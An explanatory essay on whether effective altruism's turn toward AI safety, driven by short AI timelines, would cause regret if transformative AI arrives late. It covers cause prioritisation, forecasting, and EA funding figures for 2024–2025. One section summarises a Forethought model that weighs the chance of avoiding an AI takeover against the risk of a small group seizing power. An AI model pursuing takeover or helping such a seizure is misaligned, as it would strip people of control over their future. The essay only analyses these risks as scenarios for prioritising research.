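# Regret if effective altruism reorients around short AI timelines that prove wrong

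## Causes, AI timelines and what it means for a forecast to be wrong

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement whose members use evidence and reasoning to find the ways of helping others that do the most good with a given amount of money or time. It took shape between 2009 and 2011, largely at the University of Oxford. Its early members gave mainly to charities that fight poverty and disease in poor countries. Over the past decade, part of the movement has turned towards artificial intelligence (AI), in some cases because people expect AI to transform the world within a few years. If they are mistaken, some people and animals will have missed out on help that the same money and work could have provided. People inside and outside the movement disagree about how large that loss would be and whether it is worth risking.

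### Effective altruism and its causes

In 2009, the philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill launched Giving What We Can, whose members pledge a tenth of their income to effective charities. The Centre for Effective Altruism's *CEA press kit* dates the term "effective altruism" to 2011, along with the centre itself and 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers. The centre now lists four major focus areas: global health and development, animal welfare, biosecurity and AI safety. People in the movement call these cause areas, meaning broad problems to which they direct money and careers. *Why do effective altruists support the causes we do* sets out an older division by beneficiary: people alive now, animals, and beings who will live in the future. A donor who changes causes therefore often changes who receives the help.

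Effective altruists compare causes by scale, neglectedness and tractability. Scale is how many individuals a problem affects and how badly. Neglectedness is how little effort others already put into it, which matters because the first people to work on a problem tend to find the easiest gains. Tractability is how much of the problem extra effort would solve. The introductory essay *What is effective altruism?* illustrates the first two with pandemics. COVID-19 killed over 21 million people, while terrorism killed about 500,000 in fifty years, yet the United States spent around $8 billion a year on preventing pandemics and around $280 billion on counterterrorism. Factory farming also looks neglected. Nearly 10 billion animals a year pass through American factory farms, but advocacy against the practice received $97 million a year when pet shelters received about $5 billion.

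Bed nets are a priority mostly because of their tractability. GiveWell, an organisation that evaluates charities, estimated that insecticide-treated nets save a child's life for about $5,500 on average. That estimate is old, but governments in rich countries typically spend over $1 million for the same result. Global health is the main example of a proven cause, an area with programmes whose effects researchers have measured. Farmed animal welfare is another, though the measurement is weaker. Campaigners can count the companies that have promised to stop buying eggs from caged hens (over 2,200, according to the essay), but it is harder to measure how much a hen's life improves.

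AI safety, the effort to prevent catastrophe from advanced AI, scores highly on scale. It also scored highly on neglectedness when the essay appeared, because only a couple of hundred researchers were working on keeping AI systems in line with human values. Its tractability is harder to judge, because nobody can count the lives saved by preventing a disaster that has not happened.

AI was an early concern of effective altruism, though not the main one. Luke Muehlhauser's *Four focus areas of effective altruism* (2013) ranked the areas roughly by size: poverty reduction, work on the movement itself, the far future, and animal suffering. AI came under the far future, where Muehlhauser placed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which was trying to work out how to build a "Friendly AI". Three years later, Karnofsky's *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*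 (2016) announced that Open Philanthropy, a large funder since renamed Coefficient Giving, would make risks from advanced AI a major priority that year.

Ten years on, AI safety gets the most emphasis of any cause in the movement, but global health has for many years received much more money, according to Zachary Robinson, who heads the Centre for Effective Altruism (eNCA, *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story*, 2026). 80,000 Hours has made AI the focus of its strategy. In *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*, MacAskill (2025) wrote that some people see EA as a legacy project that will fade as AI safety grows, while others want to return to the classic causes. He proposed that EA take on the whole transition to a world with advanced AI, including questions that AI safety has traditionally left out.

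### Transformative AI and AI timelines

Karnofsky's announcement also defined "transformative AI", a term that much of the later argument depends on. He roughly defined it as AI that brings about a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. He also gave a more detailed definition that AI could meet in several ways, one of which was being able to do the tasks that made up most of the world's full-time jobs in 2016, at about the cost of employing people. Unlike the rough definition, this jobs test is about AI's capabilities rather than its effect on the world. Karnofsky warned that neither definition strictly implied the other.

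This distinction is easy to miss, and Muehlhauser reported in *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”* that most people who encountered the definition misunderstood it. LessWrong's *Transformative AI*, an entry on a discussion site popular with AI safety researchers, distinguishes the term, which refers to effects, from "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) and "superintelligence", which refer to capabilities. Ord takes a similar approach in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026). He looks for civilisation-scale changes, such as a doubling of the global rate of technological progress or permanent unemployability for half of all people, though he also counts the point at which AI could take over from humanity if its goals were bad.

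A person's AI timelines are the probabilities they assign to when transformative AI, or some other stated level of AI, will arrive. Short timelines put arrival within about five years, and long timelines put it ten or more years away. A careful forecaster spreads probability across many years instead of picking one date. Ord's median is 2038, so he thinks arrival before that year is about as likely as arrival after it. He gives an 80% chance that arrival is between 3 and 100 years away.

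Such probability distributions usually peak early and then trail off slowly, so the most likely year can be misleading. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster well known for short timelines, considers 2028 the most likely year for AI that matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, but according to Ord's Forethought essay, he gives only a 27% chance of its arriving by then. Ord argues that everyone should spread their probability over a wide range of dates, because well-informed experts disagree and many are themselves unsure. He also thinks that part of the public disagreement is illusory. Someone who says AI could transform the world in a few years may hold the same probabilities as someone who says ten or twenty years is more likely.

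A single outcome rarely refutes a timeline. If someone gives a 1 in 5 chance of transformative AI within five years and it doesn't arrive, that is what they thought would probably happen. Saying that a short timeline "proved wrong" means that AI's effects came late, after people had acted on the chance that they would come soon. It doesn't tell us whether those people had good grounds for their probabilities.

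### The charge

Critics start by arguing that short timelines don't meet EA's own standards. EA won its reputation by asking for evidence before giving money, and its proven causes have that evidence. *Beware of non evidence based argumentation* (2026) argues that many recent forecasts rest on narrative and ad hoc models, and lack what policy-makers would call evidence. In *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble*, Bouchard (2025) asks how a movement built on rigorous evaluation of charities came to accept such arguments. Bouchard adds that forecasters push their dates back as the dates approach, and compares this to Elon Musk promising every year that self-driving Teslas were about a year away.

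A wrong forecast would harm other people, and the forecaster would suffer nothing comparable. The Centre for Effective Altruism teaches that "every choice to support one cause means not supporting another." A child who dies of malaria in 2027 for lack of a net is not helped if donors go back to funding nets in 2035.

The strongest form of the charge is about timing, and it can be made even if AI is important. Bouchard was writing about the world-historical importance of AGI in 2015 and still thinks it will probably come. If transformative AI is twenty years off, donors could have bought bed nets first and paid for much of the safety research later, with a better idea of what kind of AI they were dealing with.

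The complaint about evidence is fair, since no trial can measure when an unprecedented technology will arrive, and Karnofsky said in 2016 that the only defensible position on the date was one of very high uncertainty. But the belief that AI will not change much for decades is also a forecast, and it rests on the same sort of judgement. A donor who values a child's survival partly for the forty or fifty years of ordinary life ahead relies on that forecast, usually without saying so. Sceptics have also been wrong before. In *The AI people have been right a lot*, Matthews (2026) recalls attending an EA conference dominated by AI risk as a journalist in 2015, and fearing that speculation was drawing the movement away from the world's poorest people and from animals. He now concludes that he was wrong to dismiss the subject. Some of Bouchard's evidence has dated quickly. The claim that AI could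 do little of practical value for businesses was open to challenge in December 2025 and can't be defended a year later.

### How a short timeline can prove wrong

A donor who acts on a short timeline can end up disappointed for quite different reasons, and the lesson depends on which it was.

AI capabilities may arrive late. Present methods might reach a limit that only new ideas can overcome, or investors might lose patience and stop funding the work. Bouchard expects a crash of this kind. In these cases the forecast is plainly wrong. But if governments or companies slow AI down because safety advocates persuaded them to, the delay is a success for the advocates and not evidence against their forecast. Bouchard predicts that believers will give this explanation whatever the facts are, and the warning is fair. Anyone who gives it should be able to point to the law or decision that caused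 the delay.

AI capabilities could also arrive on schedule while the world changes slowly. Even if an AI system could diagnose malaria as well as any doctor, people would still have to deliver bed nets and pay nurses. Farmers replace barns when the old ones wear out, and ministries of health work to annual budgets and need legal authority for much of what they do. A forecaster could therefore be right about what AI can do while clinics, poultry sheds and government offices change little.

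As of late 2026, this possibility deserves more attention than it usually gets. Capabilities are advancing fast, so a long technological delay is less likely than it seemed a year ago. Ord mentions a February article in *Nature* that argued the best existing systems already count as AGI. He sets the bar somewhat higher but agrees that the point is now debatable. If people can argue that AGI is already here while malaria wards are still full, then a timeline for capabilities is a poor guide to how long the proven causes will stay useful.

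If AI capabilities advance as predicted but adoption is slow, whether a donor was wrong to move their money depends on their reason. It would have been a mistake to stop buying bed nets because AI would soon defeat malaria. But a donor who worried that powerful systems might escape human control may not have been wrong, since that danger depends on what the systems can do and could arise before hospitals adopt them.

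Finally, transformative AI may come exactly when people expected, and the AI work may have made no difference or made matters worse. In *Maybe it was worse to be right about AI*, a reply to Matthews, henryaj raises the possibility that it made matters worse. One commenter under Bouchard's post points out that proposals for making AI go well often contradict one another, so they cannot all have been good uses of money. These are serious doubts about AI safety as a cause, but a perfect forecast would not remove them. They lower the value of moving money to AI whether timelines are short or long, so they do not count as ways for a timeline to prove wrong.

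### Regret, before and after the fact

In decision theory, regret is the value of the best choice available, given what turned out to be true, minus the value of the choice a person made. It is zero when the person happened to choose best, and positive otherwise. A donor can have high regret in this sense without feeling regretful.

A donor who has given $5,500 a year to bed nets switches to AI safety, and five years pass without transformative AI. If the research has produced nothing useful and nets were the best use of the money, the donor's regret is about five children's lives at GiveWell's old figure. If AI arrives in 2038 and some of the early research proves useful then, the regret is smaller. If AI had arrived in the third year and the research had helped to avert a catastrophe, the donor might have had no regret, while a neighbour who stayed with bed nets would have had some.

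These are all ex post judgements, based on how things turned out. An ex ante judgement is about whether the choice was reasonable given what the donor knew at the time, and the two can differ. Ord gives an example from his own work, in which he bets on longer timelines. A book takes about five years to have much effect, and he sees a 1 in 5 chance that transformative AI will come first and make the effort pointless. The book therefore keeps about 80% of the value he would otherwise expect from it. He writes that there is "a 1 in 5 chance I'd be kicking myself", but he thinks writing a book can still be the right decision. A donor who stops funding bed nets because of the same 1 in 5 chance should expect to look foolish four times out of five. The gift can still be reasonable, because the fifth case might matter enough to outweigh the other four.

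The donor's choice would be unreasonable if the reasoning behind it was faulty at the time. The donor might have put the chance at 80% when the evidence supported 10%, or never considered what the money would have done if spent on bed nets. In the discussion under Bouchard's post, one commenter argued that a 10% chance of transformative AI this decade justifies EA's present spending on it, even after subtracting the good that the money would have done elsewhere. Another replied that this depends on how likely AI is to arrive in later decades, and on how probable and how damaging other catastrophes are. Both were arguing about what to do given the evidence available beforehand, so reaching 2030 without transformative AI would not by itself prove either of them right.

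The outcome of a forecast still gives some evidence about whom to trust. Suppose one forecaster gave a 20% chance of transformative AI by a certain year, another gave 90%, and it has not arrived by then. The first gave that outcome an 80% chance and the second 10%, so someone who had trusted them equally should now favour the first by eight to one. Several postponed dates are stronger evidence than one. Bouchard asks only that forecasters who keep postponing go back to their starting assumptions and work forward again, even if they reach the same conclusion, and does not treat every postponement as a disgrace.

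## Why short timelines lead people to leave other causes

A forecast of short AI timelines gives donors a reason to stop buying bed nets only when combined with a further belief. Some people in EA believe that work on other causes is now nearly worthless because of AI. Others believe that bed nets do as much good as ever but that work on AI does more. Both beliefs can lead to the same donation, but different events would show them to be mistaken.

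### Undercutting

Clatterbuck and a co-author at Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that compares ways of doing good, examined the undercutting view in July 2025. They had heard it at an EA conference in the San Francisco Bay Area, often from people working on other causes who had begun to doubt their own projects. Potential funders had told them similar things. They found three arguments for it.

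The argument they heard most is optimistic. If AI becomes far more capable than people and is also aligned, meaning it reliably does what people want, it could eradicate malaria and make factory farms obsolete. Money spent on those problems today would then look wasted. A user of the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, raised the same point in *AI can solve all EA problems, so why keep focusing on them?* (2025). One reply gave uncertainty about when such AI will arrive as a main reason to keep working on poverty and animal welfare.

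Clatterbuck and a co-author also begin with timing, arguing that even if AI solves these problems in five years, five years of saved lives are worth having. They add that the same argument would count against working on AI safety, because an AI able to solve everything could presumably solve the problems of AI safety as well. This second reply only partly works, since somebody has to align the AI first.

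Their main objection is that many of these problems persist for reasons other than a shortage of intelligence. After a solution is invented, using it still requires hardware, energy, data, and compatibility with existing systems. Laws can also prevent its use, and an aligned AI might well obey them. If it did, people would still have to campaign to change those laws, as they do now.

They used factory farming as a test case. AI might find a way to grow meat at a fraction of today's cost, but they thought companies would need years to build the plants. A commenter replied that with enough capital, companies could build many plants at once, perhaps within a couple of years of AI designing an efficient process. The reply conceded this but argued that culture and law could still slow the change, because shoppers have been slow to accept substitutes and meat companies will use AI to defend their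 business. It also allowed that very cheap substitutes might change people's habits quickly. So the case for animal advocacy under short timelines depends more on a guess about how long people would resist a cheaper product than on a guess about technology.

An aligned AI might not try to end factory farming. Most people buy what the farms produce, and an AI that serves their present preferences could make the farms more profitable and much larger. Ordinary animal advocacy might prevent this, for example by changing people's attitudes to animals before AI systems learn those attitudes.

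These replies support continued advocacy more strongly than continued research. Clatterbuck and a co-author argue that AI will at first still need people to collect data, such as the rate of foot sores among farmed chickens, and that technical and ethical limits will restrict experiments on humans. But they accept that AI is likely to take over much of this work in the longer run. A donor choosing between a ten-year research programme and a campaign that could win next year therefore has some reason to prefer the campaign.

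Another argument for leaving other causes is that if misaligned AI is going to kill everyone, no child saved from malaria will grow up, and the best thing anyone can do for poor people or animals is to prevent the disaster. Clatterbuck and a co-author compare this with nuclear war, which would also make most present work futile. Few people conclude that everyone should drop all other work to prevent nuclear war. But in *The Precipice*, Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next hundred years at about 1 in 1,000 from nuclear weapons and 1 in 10 from AI, though he has since adjusted the figures slightly. Nuclear weapons also already exist, while companies are still developing advanced AI, so working on AI safety now may be like working to reduce the risk from nuclear weapons in 1943, before the first one was built.

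Those are good reasons to take AI more seriously than nuclear war, but they don't make other work worthless. If the chance of an AI catastrophe is 10%, then in the other 90% of cases the children saved by bed nets still grow up. The risk of extinction reduces the value of work more when its benefits come later. A commenter on Matthews's essay noted that a company's promise to stop buying eggs from caged hens is worth almost nothing if humanity ends before the company keeps it. The objection also applies to bed nets, because the usual estimates of their value count the decades of life and earnings that follow, though another commenter thought nets were safe from it because they wear out in about three years. To dismiss bed nets on these grounds, a donor has to believe that extinction is both likely and soon.

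The third argument is that, even without utopia or extinction, AI may change costs, politics and values so much that today's plans will make no sense afterwards. It would then be better to save money, keep options open and wait until things settle. Clatterbuck and the co-author reply that people could always learn more by waiting, so anyone making this argument needs to explain why this case is special. Some knowledge will also stay useful. For example, whether chickens can suffer will probably matter as much after transformative AI as before it. And a cause that stops work for several years loses its experts, so there may be nobody left to use the savings well.

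They also suggest that if AI is as likely to help a project as to hurt it, the possibilities cancel out and the present plan remains the best choice. This is less convincing, because people often have some idea whether AI will help or hurt a project, and a twenty-year project has more ways to go wrong than a two-year one.

### What the undercutting arguments share

According to Clatterbuck and the co-author, all three arguments have roughly the same structure:

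1. Almost all of the future's value depends on how the AI transition goes, and other causes have little independent effect on it.
2. If so, the only effective thing to do is to help the transition go well.
3. The only effective way to help is to work directly on AI safety.

They admit that this wording is too strong, because someone can think AI is the most important problem without thinking everything else is worthless. But a weaker version would no longer show that other causes are worthless.

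They challenge the first two steps together. Both are most plausible if transformative AI is a single event that ends in either utopia or ruin, but it could be many changes spread over years, reaching some places long before others. Research on how to build clinics in a poor country is wasted if AI overturns the findings next year, but not if that takes twenty years. They also recall Bertrand Russell's prediction in 1951 that, barring something unforeseeable, the century would end with the extinction of humanity, a return to barbarism or a single world government. None of these happened, and diplomacy and conventional weapons continued to matter even in the field that nuclear weapons changed most. One failed prediction about a different technology is weak evidence about AI, but it shows how an intelligent person can see that a technology will change a lot and wrongly conclude that it will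 change everything.

They object to the third step because a weaker case for other work doesn't automatically make AI safety the better choice. If the transition is too chaotic for anyone to plan a malaria programme around it, it may also be too chaotic to know which safety research will help. Some of that work may do harm. People worried about AI risk helped to found and fund leading AI companies, which may have brought the danger closer.

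Work in other causes can also affect the transition. Networks that detect new pathogens, and the international agreements that support them, could help governments respond to an emergency caused by AI. Someone could answer that this makes biosecurity a kind of AI work. The authors accept that definition for the sake of argument, and point out that it removes the reason to move money, because the projects in other causes would already count as AI work.

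### Outweighing

A commenter on the Rethink Priorities post thought it had left out the main argument. The commenter wrote that most people who put AI first see value in other work, but think AI is such a big deal that helping it go well is worth more. Defending the value of bed nets therefore doesn't answer their argument. Another commenter made a similar point about careers, saying that people should ask whether they could do much more good elsewhere, not just whether their present work still does some.

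Suppose, to use an invented figure, that $1 billion of safety work lowers the chance of human extinction by 1 in 10,000. With about 8 billion people alive, that saves 800,000 lives on average. The same sum spent on malaria nets would save about 180,000 at GiveWell's old figure of $5,500 per life saved, if charities could spend that much at that price. The nets would rank second even though they are as effective as before. But if the safety work lowers the chance by only 1 in 100,000, it saves 80,000 lives and the nets rank first. The ranking depends on the size of this reduction, which nobody has measured.

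People who count future generations estimate a much larger value for work on AI. *Longtermists should work on AI*, an EA Forum post addressed to people who give great weight to the far future, argues that AI will probably be either extremely good or extremely bad, so such people can hardly be neutral about it. This assumes the all-or-nothing outcome that Clatterbuck and a co-author have questioned. If the effects of AI turn out to be large but mixed, AI may still outweigh other causes, though by less.

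Clatterbuck replied that they had chosen a narrower question because comparing whole causes was too big a project for one post. She agreed that their question would not matter much if other projects were "never undercut but always outweighed", but she doubted that this was generally true. A large project on factory farming or climate change might do enough good to compete with AI work, if AI is of little help with the problem. In other cases, AI makes the project more valuable. For example, restrictions on buying the ingredients for biological weapons are a decent investment today, when few people know how to make such weapons, but a much better one if AI supplies that knowledge.

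Those are good examples that show AI work doesn't always outweigh other work, but they don't refute the commenter's milder claim that it is *almost* always worth more. The Rethink Priorities post was not meant to refute that claim.

Another commenter proposed a middle position, that AI removes perhaps 50% to 90% of the value of other work. If campaigns against factory farming kept only 30% of their value, that could still justify moving a lot of money elsewhere. The person who replied agreed that AI may "take chunks out" of the value of many projects but rejected a standard discount, because AI could also make a problem worse, which would make working on it now more valuable.

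### What a late arrival does to each argument

Suppose transformative AI has not arrived by 2035. A donor who stopped buying bed nets in 2026 because they expected AI to end malaria soon was wrong about the nets' value. Another donor moved the same amount because they thought AI work was worth more. They never lowered their estimate of the nets' value, and the research they funded may still prove useful. If both donors funded the same research, they have the same regret, but only the first has to give up their whole argument for moving the money.

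Undercutting is also much more sensitive to delay. For AI to make a project pointless, it has to change the world before the project pays off. One commenter on the Rethink Priorities post argued that because nets last only about three years, AI should affect a donor's willingness to buy them only if it changes things within about four. Transformative AI in seven years would be early by most standards but too late to undercut this year's nets, at least for preventing malaria. Slow adoption of AI can prevent undercutting just as slow progress can.

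The two beliefs also differ in how much they lead people to give up. Someone who thinks AI work is worth more should move money only until the next dollar does as much good in either place, and a good malaria nurse with no talent for AI research should probably stay in malaria. Someone who thinks malaria work is worthless has no reason to keep any money in it, and a nurse who believes this has no reason to stay, even without anything better to do. If AI then comes late, the nurse's patients have lost their care and AI safety has gained nothing. A donor who chose to wait is in a similar but milder position, because the savings are still there in 2035.

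Donors who leave other causes because they think AI outweighs them should worry more about whether the research they fund will change anything than about whether transformative AI arrives in 2030 or 2038.

### Leverage

The date also matters because people who work on AI have to decide which future to prepare for. The value of preparing for a particular timeline depends on how probable it is and on how much good the work would do if that timeline came true, which is called leverage. High leverage can lead people to act on dates they consider unlikely. Suppose someone gives a 20% chance to transformative AI within five years, and believes that work aimed at that case would do five times as much good there as work aimed at later dates would do if AI came later. Multiplying chance by leverage gives 1.0 for the early case and 0.8 for the rest, so this person should plan mainly for the early case.

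The usual argument is that work aimed at short timelines has high leverage because few people would have time to prepare, so each one would matter more, and because AI would be more likely to escape human control. *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), by MacAskill and Mia Taylor, questions whether these reasons are enough. Forethought, a research nonprofit that studies the transition to very advanced AI, published it as a "rough research note" and has less confidence than usual in the note's methods and conclusions.

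The note compares three dates when AI might fully automate AI research and development. If this happens in 2027, one of today's leading American companies very probably gets there first. Progress then speeds up sharply because AI is improving AI, and governments have little time to react. If it happens in 2035, AI like today's will have had nearly a decade to spread through the economy, and China has a substantial chance of being in the lead. If it happens in 2045, China and the United States are about equally likely to lead, and progress after full automation is probably slower. The people now working on AI safety would also have had about twenty more years to learn and gather resources.

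MacAskill and Taylor then separate two ways of improving the long-term future. Let *p* be the probability that humanity avoids an AI takeover, and *V* the value of the future if it does. If a takeover leaves nothing of value, the expected value of the future is *p* × *V*. One way to improve it is to raise *p*, for instance through research on keeping AI under control, and the gain is the increase in *p* times *V*. The other is to raise *V*, for instance by making it harder for a small group to seize power with AI's help, and the gain is the increase in *V* times *p*.

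The usual case for focusing on short timelines is based on how much people can reduce the risk of AI takeover, but it leaves out how good the future would be if they succeeded. In a chaotic early transition, humanity might keep control of AI but still lose most of the future's value to a coup. To estimate *V*, MacAskill and Taylor each guessed the probability of clearing each of four hurdles, assuming no AI takeover and success at the earlier hurdles.

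| Hurdle (Taylor / MacAskill) | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 20 people do not end up controlling nearly everything | 76% / 80.1% | 80% / 86.5% | 75% / 80.1% |
| No other catastrophe, such as a pandemic or a great war | 97% / 98.5% | 96% / 97% | 95% / 95.5% |
| People with good enough values hold power | 57% / 16.0% | 65% / 19.5% | 55% / 13.7% |
| They reflect well and bargain successfully with others | 50% / 34.5% | 55% / 41.6% | 40% / 40.1% |
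| Resulting value of *V* | 0.21 / 0.044 | 0.27 / 0.068 | 0.14 / 0.043 |

On Taylor's figures, the future is 29% more valuable in the 2035 scenario than in the 2027 one. On MacAskill's, it is 54% more valuable, and the note summarises the two results as 30–50%. The 2027 scenario is worse mainly because a few people are more likely to seize power. The note also puts the value in the 2035 scenario at 55–90% above that in the 2045 one, which is worse mainly because authoritarian governments, especially China's, have more influence. However, Taylor's four figures for 2045 multiply to about 0.16, not 0.14. Correcting this would lower the top of the range from 90% to about 75%.

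With these numbers, someone trying to prevent a takeover should prepare for 2027 only if they could reduce the risk by at least 30–50% more in that scenario than in the 2035 one. Someone who could cut the risk by 1 percentage point in 2035 would need to cut it by at least 1.3–1.5 points in 2027.

Forethought thinks that experienced researchers and policymakers who can start at once may well clear this threshold. If AI arrives in 2027, skilled people will be scarcer than money, and nobody will have time to train many more. Funders, by contrast, need years to spend tens of billions of dollars well, because somebody has to start the organisations and train the staff. A slower transition might also give funders a long period in which they could pay for almost any number of AI systems that do safety research as well as people do. Forethought therefore advises funders to concentrate on scenarios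 nearer 2035. It advises people trying to raise *V* to look towards 2045, because humanity is more likely to avoid a takeover on longer timelines.

A funder also gains from growth. The EA community has grown by 10–25% a year in the past, according to the note. Eight more years would multiply its resources by between two and six if that growth continued and the community kept its purpose.

The estimates are fragile. MacAskill and Taylor call several of them "illegible guesses", and they disagree by a factor of three or more about whether people with good enough values will hold power. They first expected the future to be better on longer timelines but came to think this was much less clear, and they say that making the estimates on a different day could have ranked the 2027 scenario first. They regard the method as the useful result, because it requires anyone who claims high leverage for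 a date to consider what happens after humanity avoids a takeover.

Delaney, in *What timelines to act on*, leans somewhat towards short timelines and suggests planning for about the 30th percentile, the date by which a person sees a 30% chance that AI will have arrived. One reason is that people who prepare for an early date can change their plans if it passes, whereas people who prepare for a late one may have no time left to change. Delaney makes an exception for work such as building a community, which takes years however urgently people pursue it. Ord argues in a Forethought essay that AI safety is probably more neglected now than it will be later, and that in some cases this raises the value of immediate work by more than the risk of arriving too late lowers the value of slower work.

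Leverage helps people who have already chosen AI decide which date to prepare for, but it doesn't compare AI with malaria. It gives someone who donates to bed nets a reason to switch only if AI work, at its best date, does more good than the nets. If Forethought is right about funders, leverage also weakens the case for hurrying. A foundation that cut its malaria grants this year to pay for projects designed around 2027 would be moving money, the resource that Forethought thinks is least useful on that timeline.

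### AI first, the classic causes and the third way

Many people in EA now put AI first. Reardon, a former adviser at 80,000 Hours, wrote in 2026 of a growing consensus that work on transformative AI has higher expected value than work on any other cause. Other causes still matter on this view, and Reardon adds that the most committed effective altruists would turn to animal welfare "the next day" if the prospect of transformative AI disappeared. Some people who put AI first go further and are content to let EA fade. MacAskill describes them as believing that EA helped them see AI's importance about ten years before everyone else, and that they no longer need a movement for finding problems because they have found the key problem of the age.

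Others want to return to the classic causes. *The sad decline of effective altruism*, an essay by an early signer of the Giving What We Can pledge, praises GiveWell for keeping its standards and calls for the movement to focus again on the world's poorest people. The essay also turns the optimistic undercutting argument against work on AI itself. MacAskill wants people to start thinking about laws for the ownership of outer space, in case AI soon makes rapid expansion possible. If superhuman AI is coming, the essay asks, "can't the AGI angels figure that out?" That is a fair question for anyone who has dismissed malaria work on the same grounds. MacAskill answers that some decisions may be hard to reverse by the time such an AI could advise on them, but people working on malaria can give the same answer, because a child's death can't be reversed either.

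MacAskill proposes what he calls a third way, in which EA would continue its work on global health, animal welfare, AI safety and biosecurity, and add work on the risk that a small group uses AI to seize power, the effect of AI on public debate, and whether AI systems have interests that people should respect. He suggests that about 15% of people in the movement might work mainly on the new areas for now, rising to 30% or more, and that these areas might take up about half of the movement's online discussion. Few organisations hire for this work, so he expects most interested people to follow other careers until there are more.

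The proposal depends on treating AI as something that affects every cause. Clatterbuck, Moss and colleagues (2025), in *Cause prio cruxes in 2026?*, likewise observe that AI doesn't fit neatly under global health, animal welfare or existential risk. *Preparing Effective Altruism for an AI-Transformed World*, a post on the EA Forum, describes a community split between people who work on AI safety because they expect transformative AI and people who work on other causes as if it weren't coming. The post urges both groups to plan as if it probably is. For global development, MacAskill suggests, that could mean working out how the transition can most benefit the poor.

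One commenter under MacAskill's essay objected that EA does a great deal of good without new ideas, and warned against moving experienced people to the next cause too quickly. MacAskill replied that the world will probably change more in the next two decades than in the last couple of centuries, and that it would be surprising if the right priorities stayed the same throughout. His reply depends on that forecast, and the objection is stronger if the change comes late.

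The third way depends less on AI arriving soon than a plan built around 2027 does, since MacAskill thinks the new areas are comparatively more valuable if AI takes longer. He accepts that they will look unimportant to anyone who thinks an AI takeover is very likely. He also rejects going "all in", because he sees a reasonable chance that AI will not surpass humans within ten years. If it hasn't done so by the time companies can no longer raise their spending so quickly, he expects the chance of it happening in any given year to fall a lot. He plans to focus on AI for the next five years and then reassess.

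## How much money and talent has moved

According to funding figures for 2025 and 2026, spending on AI rose fast, but spending on global health rose too. Critics of the turn to AI usually assume instead that money has left the proven causes. The data on people are much poorer, and nobody has counted how many people now working on AI safety would otherwise have worked on malaria or farmed animals.

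### Money by cause

The best overall count comes from Giving What We Can, which surveys the 70 or so organisations that raise or direct money on EA principles. *Updates on the effective giving ecosystem 2026* (Moore, 2026), a memo for their annual summit, puts the total at about $2 billion in 2025, up from about $1.2 billion in 2024. About half of the 2025 money went to global health, 30% to reducing global catastrophic risks, 10% to animal welfare and 5% to climate change. The share for global catastrophic risks, which include pandemics and nuclear war as well as AI, was up from about 20% in 2024.

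When one cause takes a larger share of funding, the others can still receive more money if the total grows. Half of a $2 billion total is $1 billion for global health, which is more than it could have received in 2024. The total that year was $1.2 billion and catastrophic risks took about a fifth, leaving about $960 million for global health, animals and the climate combined.

Nearly all of the extra money for catastrophic risks came from Coefficient Giving. Multiplying Moore's rounded shares by the totals gives rough sums for everyone else:

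| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All money moved | $1.2 billion | $2 billion |
| To catastrophic risks | 20%, or $240 million | 30%, or $600 million |
| Money moved outside Coefficient Giving | $540 million | $980 million |
| To catastrophic risks | 20%, or $110 million | 10%, or $100 million |
| To global health | 60%, or $320 million | 70%, or $690 million |

Outside Coefficient Giving, the share of funding for catastrophic risks halved, while the dollar amount barely changed. Global health gained most, largely because the money GiveWell moved each year rose from about $200 million to about $490 million. A commenter on the memo pointed out that this increase coincided with cuts to government foreign aid, which may have prompted people to give more. Moore was unsure how much the cuts had contributed but expected GiveWell to keep growing.

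The count probably understates spending on AI. It leaves out several funders that did not share their figures, including the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, which Moore thinks is still moving over $10 million a year. It also includes only money that went to recipients that an impact-focused evaluator recommended or funded. For example, Founders Pledge moved about $300 million in 2025, of which $180 million qualified. The shares by cause are rough, and Moore produced them with help from an AI model.

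Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026) reports that Coefficient Giving made roughly $840 million in grants in 2025. Nearly $490 million of that went to long-term and existential risk, overwhelmingly AI safety, and about $150 million went to global health and development. Moore's shares imply a similar amount for catastrophic risks, about $500 million, but about $350 million for global health, which is some $200 million more than Jacobin's figure.

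Jacobin's article links to a public website, announced in Foerster's *EA Grants Database* (2026), that collects the grant data large EA funders publish. The site misses any grants the funders have not yet published. Soon after it opened, a user found that it listed no Coefficient Giving grants later than September, and Foerster fixed the problem. The two counts may also differ in what they include under global health. On either count, Coefficient Giving spent more on catastrophic risks than on global health in 2025.

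Global health may have lost money to the reorientation even though its funding grew. Regret depends on the best use donors could have made of the money, not on the previous year's budget. If catastrophic risks had kept their 20% share in 2025, they would have received $400 million instead of $600 million, leaving another $200 million for everything else. That $200 million is a crude estimate of how much money one year's change in priorities moved, and short timelines explain only part of it.

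Coefficient Giving more than tripled its spending on technical AI safety in a year, from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025, and paid for over 200 grants, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). The chief executive, Alexander Berger, wrote that more capable AI had made safety experiments more tractable, so that progress now depended mainly on money and talent. Someone with long timelines could accept that reason. But Berger also wrote that people with short timelines had predicted recent progress much better than he had, and that the organisation's leaders were paying more attention to the possibility that those people were right. The letter doesn't separate the two influences, so it is hard to tell how much of the increase came from short timelines. It also reports that nearly every one of the organisation's funds had a larger budget for 2026, and that its AI giving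 might not rise dramatically that year.

### A squeeze that later data removed

A 2025 analysis on the EA Forum appeared to confirm the critics' account. Its author added up large funders' published grants and found that EA funding had fallen steadily since 2022, when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed and the movement lost one of its biggest donors. The author also thought that a squeeze on global health to pay for AI and other long-term priorities was "really taking effect this year".

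The year was not over and GiveWell's records looked complete only to the end of June, so the author doubled the first half to estimate the full year. Commenters pointed out that GiveWell expected to grant about $350 million that year, some $155 million more than the estimate. They also noted that Coefficient Giving's database seemed to be missing as much as half of its 2025 spending on catastrophic risks. The figures therefore understated spending on both global health and AI.

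Another commenter compared 2022 with 2024, years with fuller records, and found that funding for global health had fallen by 9%, less than funding for long-term risks (13%) or animal welfare (23%). If global health were being squeezed, its funding would have fallen by more than the others.

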